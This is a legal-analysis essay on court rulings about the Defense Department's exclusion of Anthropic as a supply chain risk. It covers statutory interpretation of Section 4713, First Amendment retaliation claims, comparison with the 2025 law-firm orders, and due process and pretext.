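The D.C. Circuit ruled on the Section 4713 exclusion on 25 September. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, did not contradict Lin's reading of Section 3252. He accepted that she had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part, and RedState quotes him as writing that the company acted "with noble intentions". But in his view, Section 4713 does not require a bad motive.

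Katsas's argument depends on the ordinary meanings of two verbs. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, defines manipulate as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and deny as "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, Anthropic controls Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and each refusal denies the user a function. Anthropic therefore fits the definition whatever its reasons. Katsas called this a "certainty" and not merely a risk, because Anthropic already trains Claude this way.

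On this reading, the government's retreat over deployed models made little difference. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates.

The wording of Section 4713 supports Katsas's reading. Congress could have copied the 2010 definition, but in 2018 it used "any person" and "manipulate" where the older law had "adversary" and "subvert", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. The reading also makes military sense, because a commander whose system refuses an order faces the same problem whether or not the supplier meant harm. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the brief's argument that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology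 can endanger operations even without intent to sabotage.

Katsas's reasoning is weaker on the two limits in dispute, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which existed only in the contract. He could say with certainty that Claude would refuse some requests, such as for help making biological weapons, but the two sides were not arguing about those. The majority reasoned that a company able to train refusals might also use training to enforce its contract terms. Anthropic does train Claude to respect privacy, so it is easy to imagine Claude refusing to help with surveillance, but that is a prediction the department could have tested.

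The majority also had to decide whether a less drastic measure would have worked. Anthropic argued that ordinary termination would have removed Claude without branding the company a threat. Katsas replied, according to National Law Review, that termination for the same stated security reasons would have carried the same stigma. He also accepted Hegseth's wish for a "clean break" over a slow, costly review of each system. His point about stigma is doubtful, because an agency that ends a contract for convenience does not have to accuse the supplier of anything.

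Katsas also doubted that the exclusion had done much harm, since Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. Lin gave little weight to similar evidence of growth because her injunction had suspended the measures before her. Her reasoning does not fully answer Katsas's point, because the Section 4713 exclusion stayed in force during those months and evidently did not cripple the company.

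### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that Section 4713 did not cover Anthropic's conduct. She addressed only that question and took no position on Lin's separate finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

Judges commonly read a general phrase that follows a list of specific things as covering more things of the same kind. Henderson applied this rule to argue that "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", should mean manipulation that is deliberately subversive or deceptive. She found support in the law's legislative history and wrote, in passages that CCIA quotes, that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

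Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly complains that the majority relied on a dictionary although Congress's own statements point to different threats. He acknowledges that legislative history is not decisive. A dictionary is not decisive either, since dictionaries also define "manipulate" as controlling something by unfair or insidious means, and a judge still has to choose between the senses.

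The majority's choice would also make other words in the definition redundant. If manipulating a product means arranging or controlling it skilfully, every engineer who designs one does so, and "sabotage" and "maliciously" add nothing. Catch-all phrases often overlap with the examples before them, but this one would make the examples pointless.

Henderson also objected to the bargaining power this gives the department. In a passage that MeriTalk quotes, she said a contractor that enforces terms the secretary dislikes would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress intended this.

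Under her reading, a supplier that secretly trained a model to fail would still be a supply chain risk, even if it were American and believed its cause was good. The government would lose the power to designate a supplier for restrictions that the supplier openly discloses, but it could still buy from someone else.

The best reply is that even an honest supplier cannot disclose everything that might surprise a commander. Anthropic trains Claude partly on general principles, so the company cannot list in advance every request the model will refuse. That is a good reason to test a model thoroughly or keep it out of critical systems, but it does not fit well with a definition of supply chain risk that begins with sabotage.

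### How far the majority's reading reaches

The majority's definition could cover suppliers that nobody would ordinarily call a threat. National Law Review gives the example of a company that provides software over the internet and can cut off customers who do not pay. The company controls how the product operates, and a cut-off would prevent the government from using it. The same article suggests that any developer who can issue software updates might qualify, since an update changes how a program works.

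A defender of the majority can answer that meeting the definition is not enough, because the agency head must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are unavailable. Both findings would be hard to justify for the company that cuts off non-payers, because the government can avoid the problem by paying its bills, and its standard contracts require suppliers to keep working while a payment dispute is settled. But this safeguard depends on a court's willingness to examine the findings. The D.C. Circuit accepted the "clean break" in Anthropic's case without requiring the department to review its uses of Claude one by one.

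A logistics company that refuses to send its drivers into a war zone is less at risk of exclusion. Its refusal could cripple an operation, but Section 4713 concerns information technology, and the company has not manipulated any. Its position might change if it programmed its tracking software to stop working in combat areas. Even on the majority's reading, declining to perform a service differs from building a restriction into a product, although both may leave the army equally short of supplies.

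The majority's definition of a supply chain risk is hardest to defend when applied to AI models that refuse requests, because AI companies normally train their models to do so. OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models for "all lawful purposes", but the filters on its cloud service can still block the department from using a function during an operation. Under the majority's definition, OpenAI is at least as clearly a supply chain risk as the excluded supplier.

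The statute permits exclusion but does not require it, so the department can tolerate refusals it finds harmless and exclude a supplier whose restrictions interfere with its work. OpenAI also promised to allow a range of uses that Anthropic would not, and the department may reasonably trust a supplier more after such a promise, although the promise does not make the supplier's model more predictable.

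If nearly every AI developer meets the definition, it no longer separates dangerous suppliers from safe ones. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The secretary's judgment about whom to trust would largely determine which companies the government excludes, and a supplier's willingness to accept his contract terms could easily matter more than anything in its software.

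## Punishing a company for public criticism

The Defense Department told Judge Lin that it distrusted Anthropic partly because of the company's conduct in the press. A private customer may act on such a grievance, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains only government. If a supermarket stops buying from a farmer who criticised it in the local newspaper, the farmer has no free speech claim, but a public school that did the same would probably be breaking the law.

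### Why a supplier may criticise the state

Nobody has a right to a government contract, but the Supreme Court said in Perry v. Sindermann (1972) that government may not deny even a discretionary benefit because of a person's speech. Otherwise officials could use public money to silence people they had no legal power to silence. The case concerned a Texas college teacher who lost his job after criticising the college's regents.

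The Court extended this protection to contractors in two decisions on the same day in 1996. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and criticized its commissioners in letters and newspaper columns until they voted to end his contract. In Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr, the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing their work in retaliation for speech, much as it protects public employees. In O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake, which concerned political loyalty, the owner of an Illinois towing company had refused to give money to the mayor's campaign and had supported his opponent. The city then took the company off its list of towing firms, and the Court held that the owner could sue.

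Justice Antonin Scalia dissented in both cases. He saw favouritism in public contracts as an old American political practice that legislatures could restrain with bidding laws if they wished. But those laws have gaps. For example, the Federal Acquisition Regulation did not apply to Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Defense Department.

### Three elements and a shift in the burden

The D.C. Circuit majority, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), said a company must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took materially adverse action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Lin, applying Ninth Circuit law, put the second element slightly differently, asking whether the action would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking. For the third, she asked whether speech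 was a "substantial motivating factor".

Even if a company proves this much, the government can still defeat the claim by showing that it would have done the same thing without the speech. The rule comes from Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle (1977), in which a school board declined to rehire a teacher who had called a radio station about a staff dress code and had also made obscene gestures at pupils. The Supreme Court reasoned that the call should not protect a teacher whom the board would have dropped over the gestures alone. But the government cannot meet this test by showing only that it could lawfully have done the same thing.

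Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech and that the measures against the company were serious. In California, the government argued that "no speech or expressive conduct" was at issue because everything Anthropic said was connected to a contract negotiation. Lin rejected this argument in her August 2026 ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She relied mainly on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a union's bargaining with a state over pay and benefits as speech on matters of great public concern. She also cited *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a case about official pressure on a group's business partners.

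### The easier test for a government that buys

A government office could not function if every complaint by an employee had full constitutional protection. So in Pickering v. Board of Education (1968), the Supreme Court weighed a teacher's interest in speaking on matters of public concern against the school's interest in running efficiently. The Court ruled for the teacher, Marvin Pickering, who had written to a newspaper criticising how the school board raised and spent money. In Umbehr, the Court applied the same balance to contractors and told lower courts to consider the government's interests as a buyer. An agency may, for instance, have good reason to replace a public relations firm that keeps mocking the programme it was hired to promote.

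Lin held that this test did not apply to the measures against Anthropic. In the earlier cases, a government had ended a contract, declined to award one or stopped using a business, as any customer can. Trump's and Hegseth's orders went further. Hegseth forbade military contractors to deal with Anthropic even on matters unrelated to defence, and an ordinary customer cannot give orders to a supplier's other customers. Lin also thought the two men had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, which would change how other companies behaved. She regarded this as an exercise of sovereign power, which the state does not have merely as a party to a contract.

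This reasoning is most convincing for the ban on military contractors. The supply chain risk designation, taken alone, looks more like a buyer's decision, because it mostly concerns what goes into the department's own systems. But the government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the Pickering test does not cover actions outside a contractual relationship, and that the judge should look at the measures as a whole. Together, these concessions allowed Lin to apply the stricter test to all the measures. The D.C. Circuit had only the Section 4713 exclusion to review.

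Lin added that Anthropic would win even under the easier test. The government argued that publicly objecting to one contract was not speech on a matter of public concern. Lin replied that Anthropic was discussing how far government should use advanced AI. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had already said that her earlier opinion significantly helped the company's case by emphasizing this public debate.

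The government cited national security to justify the measures. Lin found them far too broad for the risk, which she called hypothetical, and thought officials had not acted as if they believed in it. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security. After the designation, the White House discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, which Anthropic had offered to government partners for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. This is good evidence that officials did not regard Anthropic as a saboteur, but weaker evidence that they were unconcerned about having its restrictions in a weapons system, since a government could consistently have that concern and still want the company's help with cybersecurity.

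She also asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Under Umbehr, the answer seems to be yes, at least if the government has no other interest to weigh against the contractor's speech.

### The same facts under two readings

The courts disagreed about causation. Lin found that public criticism had caused the government's measures and that the government had not shown it would have taken them anyway. The D.C. Circuit majority could "discern no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. In April, the same three judges had declined to suspend the exclusion during the case, in an order that called the company's refusal the "impetus" for the exclusion, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's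 "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Judge Henderson took part in that order, but she did not reach the free speech question in her September dissent.

| Events | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 and 2025 the department uses Claude under Anthropic's limits, while the company campaigns for AI safety | The limits had not made officials distrust Anthropic | The campaigning had not led officials to punish it |
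| In January 2026 Amodei publishes an essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and talks continue | Officials kept bargaining in private while others prepared a public punishment | Officials put up with the essay and kept bargaining |
| On 26 February Amodei publishes his statement, and the posts follow the next day | He criticised the government's position, and it retaliated | He gave a final refusal, and the department acted on it |
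| Hegseth's post attacks Anthropic | It condemns the company's "arrogance", rhetoric and ideology | It condemns a refusal to give "full, unrestricted access" |

The first row gives little support to either side. Anthropic's limits and its campaigning had both existed for two years without trouble, so neither alone explains why the government acted when it did. Two things changed in the months before the posts: the department demanded an "all lawful uses" clause, which Anthropic would not sign, and the argument over that clause became public.

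Part of the disagreement is about which speech matters. The majority in the D.C. Circuit asked whether officials had punished Anthropic for its "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Officials had tolerated that support for years, so the question was fairly easy to answer. Lin was concerned with criticism of the department itself during a live dispute. Tolerance of a general essay on AI and democracy does not show how Hegseth would react to a chief executive telling the public that the department had made an unacceptable demand.

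Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and public criticism, so their effects are hard to separate. The government says the department "still would have assessed the same risk" if he had sent the same refusal in a private email. The best evidence for this is Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February, which came two days before the statement and tied the threatened designation to the contract term. Lin noted that Hegseth did not raise a designation until after news coverage of the dispute, and that Amodei had also discussed AI weapons in a New York Times interview on 12 February. Publicity may therefore have prompted the ultimatum, but Hegseth's condition for lifting the threat was a signature rather than an end to public comment.

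Anthropic's best evidence is the memorandum Emil Michael wrote to justify the designation. Michael complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department, had used the talks for its own public relations and had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memorandum is unusually direct proof of motive because it gives Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason for excluding the company. In the passage Reason reproduces, the majority responds to the language of Hegseth's post but not to these complaints.

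Lin slightly overstated the memorandum when she wrote that Michael found a supply chain risk "principally" because of Anthropic's public conduct. He described the risk as rising in four stages, first when Anthropic insisted on its terms, then when it supposedly asked for a role in approving operations, then because of the press, and finally when it asked about the use of Claude in a military operation. Although the press accounts for only one stage, it is still a substantial factor, which moves the burden to the government, but it remains open whether the other three would have led to the same decision.

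The posts are less clear than either court suggests. Both Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin read this as a complaint about public pressure because the private talks had been polite, but Trump's sentence goes on to say that Anthropic wanted to force the department to obey its terms of service, so he may have meant the contract. The majority played down insults such as "virtue-signaling", reasoning that "such rhetoric seldom provides a sound basis" for judging official action. Politicians insult companies for many reasons, so courts have reason not to treat every angry post as proof of an illegal motive. But these insults appeared in the same post as the order, which makes them harder to set aside than remarks made on another occasion. Lin used this difference to distinguish the case from a Ninth Circuit decision that had upheld an executive order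 despite hostile remarks in talking points issued alongside it.

The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had been angry about speech, but Lin gave this little weight. Michael's hopeful email of 4 March suggested to her that officials were willing to make a quiet deal once they had punished Anthropic in public. The email fits the government's account about as well, since a buyer who wants a contract term will keep asking for it. Lin also argued that signing would not have saved Anthropic, because the government now says it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, which offered to spare Anthropic if it signed.

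Anthropic's refusal was almost certainly one cause of its exclusion from defence systems, and the memorandum makes public criticism a likely second cause. Whether the exclusion would have happened without the criticism is harder to decide than either court acknowledged. The refusal explains the wider measures less well. A department that cannot use Claude as it wishes has a reason to replace it, but that gives the housing finance regulator no reason to do the same, or a defence contractor's marketing department any reason to stop dealing with Anthropic. Lin made a similar point when she first blocked the measures in March, writing that the department "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*).

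The two rulings can partly coexist because Lin was reviewing broader measures than the D.C. Circuit. But they conflict over the supply chain designations, which Hegseth signed on the same day in the same dispute. Lin decided the question by summary judgment. The government can naturally argue on appeal that two appeals judges took the opposite view of much the same events.

### When a company publishes its limits only after losing the contract

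Suppose a developer privately tells the Defense Department that its model must not be used to launch weapons without a person's approval. The department turns the developer down. A week later, the developer publishes its terms and calls the department reckless.

The department acted lawfully when it declined the contract if the terms were the real reason. The publication came later, so it cannot have caused that decision. Lin used the same reasoning against the government when it cited a leaked memorandum in which Amodei had criticised the department to his staff. The leak appeared in the press on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, so it could not have been a reason for the designation.

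The company might argue that its refusal was itself speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) describes Anthropic's stance as principled and "even noble" but concludes that "the refusal itself is not speech". Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006) supports that conclusion. Law schools had restricted military recruiters in protest at the ban on openly gay service members, and the Supreme Court held that Congress could require equal access because the schools' conduct conveyed a message only when they explained it. Dorf on Law allows for an exception if the government forces a company to create custom expression, since a language model is in some sense built out of expression.

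In *Anthropic v. Department of War*, a brief published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that Anthropic's design choices for its models are protected expression. Even if they are right, the government must still be able to reject a product that does not suit it, just as an army that commissions a recruitment film can turn down the script. Their argument would matter more if the government punished the company beyond rejecting its product.

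Criticism does not lose protection just because it is private. In Givhan v. Western Line Consolidated School District (1979), the Supreme Court held that a teacher's private complaints to her principal were protected. The developer might therefore have a claim if the department would have accepted its terms but rejected the company because its negotiator called military surveillance immoral. The claim would be harder to win if the company had never worked for the department, because Umbehr left open whether companies bidding for a first contract have the same rights as existing contractors. The Third Circuit ruled in McClintock v. Eichelberger (1999) that they do not, but the Fifth Circuit ruled in Oscar Renda Contracting v. City of Lubbock (2006) that they do.

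Publication becomes important if the department then takes a further step, such as barring the company's model from other contractors' products. That step would not be retaliation if officials had decided on it before the company went public, and a dated document would be good proof of that. It would also be easier to defend if the article revealed something new about the product. For instance, if the company announced that its next model would refuse all targeting tasks, officials could use the announcement as evidence of what they would be buying. They would be reacting to a fact about the model, which would have justified the same response if the company had disclosed it in a private letter.

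If the article only repeats in public what the company had already said in private, a new penalty is much harder to explain, because the department has learned nothing new about the risk. It has only lost some control over the public argument, and the First Amendment does not let it punish a company to avoid embarrassment. Officials could still prevail by proving that they would have imposed the penalty even without the article, since a company should not be able to avoid exclusion by publishing an angry article just before a decision it expects to lose.

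Anthropic's case is harder to judge than this one because the threat, the public statement and the refusal all happened within four days. The department had known about the two limits for months, so it learned nothing new about Claude from Amodei's statement. It did learn that Anthropic would not change its mind before the deadline, and a buyer could legitimately act on that.

### The 2025 orders against law firms

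A year before the Anthropic dispute, Trump used government contracts against law firms whose clients, cases or lawyers he objected to. In his executive order of 6 March 2025 against Perkins Coie, he complained that the firm had represented Hillary Clinton, his opponent in the 2016 election. He then issued similar orders against Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Susman had represented the voting machine maker Dominion in defamation suits over false claims that its machines had rigged the 2020 election.

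The orders suspended lawyers' security clearances and restricted their access to federal buildings and officials. They also pressured the firms through their clients. *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, explains that government contractors had to disclose any business they did with Susman. Agencies then had to take steps to end any contract for which the contractor had hired the firm. Nearly twenty of Susman's clients did business with the government or had affiliates that did. A client could protect its government work by changing lawyers, much as a defence contractor could protect its work by dropping Claude.

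Trump justified this as a refusal to let taxpayers subsidise activities against American interests. The government has wide freedom to choose what it pays for, but the Supreme Court held in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013) that the government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. A law firm's work on an election lawsuit is unrelated to, for example, the aircraft parts that another of the firm's clients sells to the Air Force.

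By the end of June 2025, four district judges had permanently blocked the orders against all four firms in full, all on First Amendment grounds and some on other grounds too. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that no earlier president had issued such orders against a prominent law firm. The disclosure rule for contractors particularly concerned her, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Perkins Coie v. U.S. Department of Justice*, and she observed that Trump had withdrawn threatened penalties from firms that gave him what he wanted.

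Causation was easier to show in these cases than in Anthropic's. The orders cited the firms' cases, causes or choice of lawyers as reasons for the sanctions, though not always clearly. The order against Susman did not explain its accusation about elections, but the government did not dispute that it referred to the firm's work for Dominion and state election officials. The firms had not refused a contract term, and the government was not complaining about a product that failed to meet its needs, so it could not offer the explanation that persuaded the D.C. Circuit majority in Anthropic's case. It had to argue that the conduct was unprotected or that the president had the power to act anyway.

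In March 2026 the Justice Department told the appeals court that it would drop its appeals, withdrew the request a day later without explanation, and filed its brief that Friday. CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms* quotes the department's argument that courts cannot tell the president "what to say" or how to handle security clearances. The department also defended the president's power to have agencies investigate racial discrimination in hiring, and accused the district judges of striking down whole orders without considering their lawful parts. The point about clearances has some force, since courts have long been reluctant to review them, but it does little to justify the provisions on contractors, which a court could block separately.

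A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit heard the appeals on 14 May. Reuters' *US appeals court questions Trump’s push to punish major law firms* (2026) reports that the government argued that a firm's business relationships, including its choice of lawyers, are not protected speech, and that the panel was sceptical. The Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026) reports that Paul Clement, a former solicitor general who represented the firms, replied that lawyers cannot serve their clients properly while "walking on eggshells for fear of reprisals".

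The appeals were still undecided on 19 November, when Clement said he could imagine the administration going to the Supreme Court, particularly if the appeals judges disagreed with one another (Simson (2026), *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*). Two days earlier, Knezevich (2026) reported in *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals* that a federal judge in Washington had ordered the White House to produce communications and records about the executive orders and its agreements with other firms. Investigators of the JEDI contract never got comparable access to what the White House had told defence officials.

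## Notice, stated reasons and what the courts ordered

Hegseth ended his post of 27 February about Anthropic with the words "This decision is final." His department completed the paperwork for the supply chain designations four days later. The officials who prepared it already knew what they were supposed to find, because the president and Hegseth had both announced it publicly.

If a leader says in advance what result he wants, officials may write up the decision without checking the facts behind it, and the company may be harmed before anyone notices a mistake. Required procedures can still help by bringing in someone neutral or letting the company respond.

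### What the law required and what officials did

Hegseth had to follow the steps in Section 3252, his department's regulations under it, and Section 4713. The opinions of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit describe these requirements and how the department handled them.

| Required step | Source | What the department did |
|---|---|---|
| Consult procurement or other relevant officials | Section 3252 | Two senior officials reported that they had done so |
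| Obtain a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence | Department regulation | Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it |
| Find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Both statutes | Hegseth signed the findings, but the file in the California case discusses no alternative |
| Tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work | Section 3252 | Hegseth sent six identical letters without this discussion |
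| Notify the supplier and let it respond before the decision, unless national security is urgent | Section 4713 | Hegseth declared the matter urgent, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March, after he had signed |

Michael told the court that his office had taken over risk assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025, but he did not say that anyone had amended the regulation or that his intelligence colleague was unavailable. The change may have been sensible, since his staff probably knew more about AI models than the intelligence office did. But Michael was also the department's negotiator, and he had just failed to get his terms from Anthropic when he assessed how dangerous it was. Hegseth could have changed the regulation, but under the Accardi decision he had to follow it until he did.

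Hegseth's finding on less intrusive measures repeats the statute almost word for word. Michael later said that the department had considered alternatives, but he named none. Judge Lin concluded that Hegseth had stated the finding without doing the reasoning it required. The letters to Congress also gave the conclusion without any reasoning that the committees could question.

### When a company has a right to be heard first

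The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without due process, and American companies can rely on it. An official's insult triggers this protection only if the government also takes away a legal right, a combination that lawyers call "stigma plus". In Paul v. Davis (1976), the Supreme Court rejected the claim of a man whom police had named as a shoplifter on a flyer, because he had lost only his reputation. The Court had found both stigma and the loss of a right in Wisconsin v. Constantineau (1971), in which a police chief posted notices in liquor shops that labelled a woman an excessive drinker and barred anyone from selling to her.

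A supplier usually claims the right to compete for government work on the same terms as everyone else, and need not prove that it would have won a contract. Lin held that Anthropic lost this right when Trump and Hegseth shut it out of federal and defence work, and that officially treating a company as an adversary of the United States plainly harms its reputation.

Judges use the test in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976) to decide how much process a company should get, and when. They weigh the company's interest against the government's, including the cost and delay of extra procedure, and consider how likely a mistake is without that procedure. Lin gave heavy weight to the risk of a mistake. Michael's memorandum assumed that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The company could have corrected this in a letter, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it had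 sued.

Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier, on 18 August 2026. The Defense Department had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The label damaged Hesai's reputation and automatically disqualified it from certain government contracts and financial assistance, which satisfied the stigma-plus test. According to Lin's account of the ruling, the department should have notified Hesai, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing before deciding. The government could skip these steps only if it showed a specific need for urgency.

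Five weeks later, the D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's due process claim. It reasoned that the department had promptly told the company of its exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object. According to National Law Review, the majority held that a hearing after the exclusion was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly.

The two D.C. Circuit rulings are consistent if speed was necessary in Anthropic's case but not in Hesai's. Section 4713 expressly allows an agency head to delay notice for an urgent national security interest, provided the supplier gets a chance to respond as soon as practicable. So the dispute is mostly about how closely judges should examine a defense secretary's statement that he could not wait.

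### Urgency, wartime and deference

The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, while the United States was fighting Iran and American forces were using Claude. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's access to AI during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted by Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He argued that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems.

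The department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, in the same war that supposedly made the exclusion urgent. That left time to ask Anthropic for a written response, even with a deadline of only a week. A gradual withdrawal is sensible, since removing a working system overnight could endanger troops. Still, a wartime government may not be able to hold a hearing before every decision about a supplier, and contractors might have kept building Claude into new systems while Anthropic prepared its reply, which would have made it harder to remove.

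Lin contrasted this with freezing the bank accounts of a suspected terrorist group, which could move its money if the government warned it. Anthropic could do nothing comparable, because it had no access to models already installed and the department decided when to install new ones. The government also argued that Section 3252 lets it limit what it discloses, but it had filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

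The government also argued more broadly that courts should defer to it because judges know little about military risk and a mistaken order could lead to deaths. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, Bloomberg Government reported. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on security but cited Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court said that security concerns do not "warrant abdication of the judicial role".

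Judges can defer to an official's prediction about an enemy's behavior without accepting every factual claim the official makes alongside it. Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, argues that courts must distinguish genuine security judgments from pretexts. Michael's claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation deserved little deference once the government stopped defending it.

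### A reason written after the decision

The leading modern case on pretext concerns the census. In 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But Ross had begun trying to add the question soon after taking office, and his staff had looked for another department to request it.

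In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court held that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had the power to add a citizenship question to the census and enough evidence to justify it. It still set his decision aside because his stated reason was contrived and did not match how he had made the decision. The Court did not object to Ross having a preference in advance, or to his having unstated reasons alongside a genuine stated one. Ross could have tried again with an honest explanation, but the administration gave up as the deadline for printing the census forms approached.

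Lin found a similar mismatch in Anthropic's case. Michael's memorandum came one business day after Hegseth's post, and the designation followed a day later. The only earlier document offered in support was a contractor's background report dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. Lin wrote that the report contained no evidence of the alleged risks.

The government cited Biden v. Texas (2022), in which the Supreme Court let the homeland security secretary reconsider an immigration policy even though he already leaned towards ending it. But the department in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had studied before. Speed is weaker evidence of pretext in wartime, though Michael had been negotiating with Anthropic for months. If he had come to fear sabotage during that time, one would expect some record of it from before the announcement.

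The government's shift in argument from installed models to future versions of Claude also counted against it. The Jones Walker law firm observed after the April order that the technical case for the Section 4713 designation would fail if the D.C. Circuit agreed with Lin that Anthropic could not reach installed models. In a reply brief quoted by Law&Crime, Anthropic argued that "the Secretary's retreat alone renders his action unlawful". Courts generally judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, a rule from SEC v. Chenery (1943). But Michael's memorandum had already mentioned hidden flaws in new models as a secondary concern, so the government had not invented this reason in court. The D.C. Circuit majority upheld the exclusion without relying on the abandoned claim about installed models.

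In an email on 4 March, Michael described a deal as "very close", two days after he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The email was not in the department's administrative record, but Lin admitted it under an exception for bad faith after finding substantial signs of pretext in the record itself. She added that she would have reached the same result without the email.

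The email does not fit well with a fear of sabotage, since signing would not make a company that might commit sabotage more trustworthy. It makes more sense if Hegseth wanted Anthropic to give up its limits and used the designation to pressure or replace the company. He said as much in public when he demanded "full, unrestricted access". His motive was therefore less hidden than Ross's, and the main evidence of pretext is the difference between what he told the public and what his department put in the file.

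That difference matters more under Section 3252, which requires an adversary, than under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of Section 4713. If built-in restrictions are enough to justify exclusion, the government's public complaint is close to a lawful reason, and the government has less need of a pretext.

### Would a hearing have changed the decision?

The Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to consider whether a procedural error did any harm, so courts do not cancel a decision over every error. If an agency sends a notice to the wrong office but the company receives it anyway, starting again would waste everyone's time.

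The government argued that its errors were harmless, citing Hegseth's "commitment to his course of action". Lin applied a Ninth Circuit rule that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. She reasoned that Hegseth had committed himself on incomplete information and might have changed his mind with better information, and that no one could know what Congress would have done with a proper explanation. She quoted the Hesai decision, in which the D.C. Circuit said it "cannot presume" that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference.

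The D.C. Circuit majority reached the opposite conclusion in Anthropic's case. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to the rehearing petition, the majority treated the procedural failings as harmless because process before the designation "would not have affected the [Secretary's] decision".

Later events partly support the majority. Anthropic contested the exclusion after it was imposed, and the department reaffirmed it on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). But by then, reversing the decision would have meant admitting a public mistake during a lawsuit. An official who hears the same arguments before announcing a decision has less to lose by accepting them.

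A hearing would probably have changed at least the department's reasons, since the government abandoned its main technical claim once Anthropic answered it in court. Without that claim, an intelligence official who had no part in the negotiations might have recommended something milder, such as barring Claude from particular weapons systems. Hegseth might have rejected the advice, but Congress and the courts would then have seen that he had considered it and why he disagreed.

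If judges treat a leader's determination as proof that following procedure would have made no difference, the most determined leaders have the least reason to follow it. A secretary who announces a final decision on social media would be safer in court than one who keeps an open mind, because only the second secretary's errors could have affected the outcome. Under the opposite rule, a court may send a decision back only for the same official to repeat it with better paperwork. But the delay gives the company time to find other customers and Congress time to object, and the official may not succeed on the second attempt. Ross, for example, never managed to add his census question.

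### The court orders and where the cases stand

| Date in 2026 | Case | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Both | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 26 March | California | Lin temporarily blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation |
| 2 April | California | The government appeals to the Ninth Circuit |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | The panel refuses to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion but speeds up the case |
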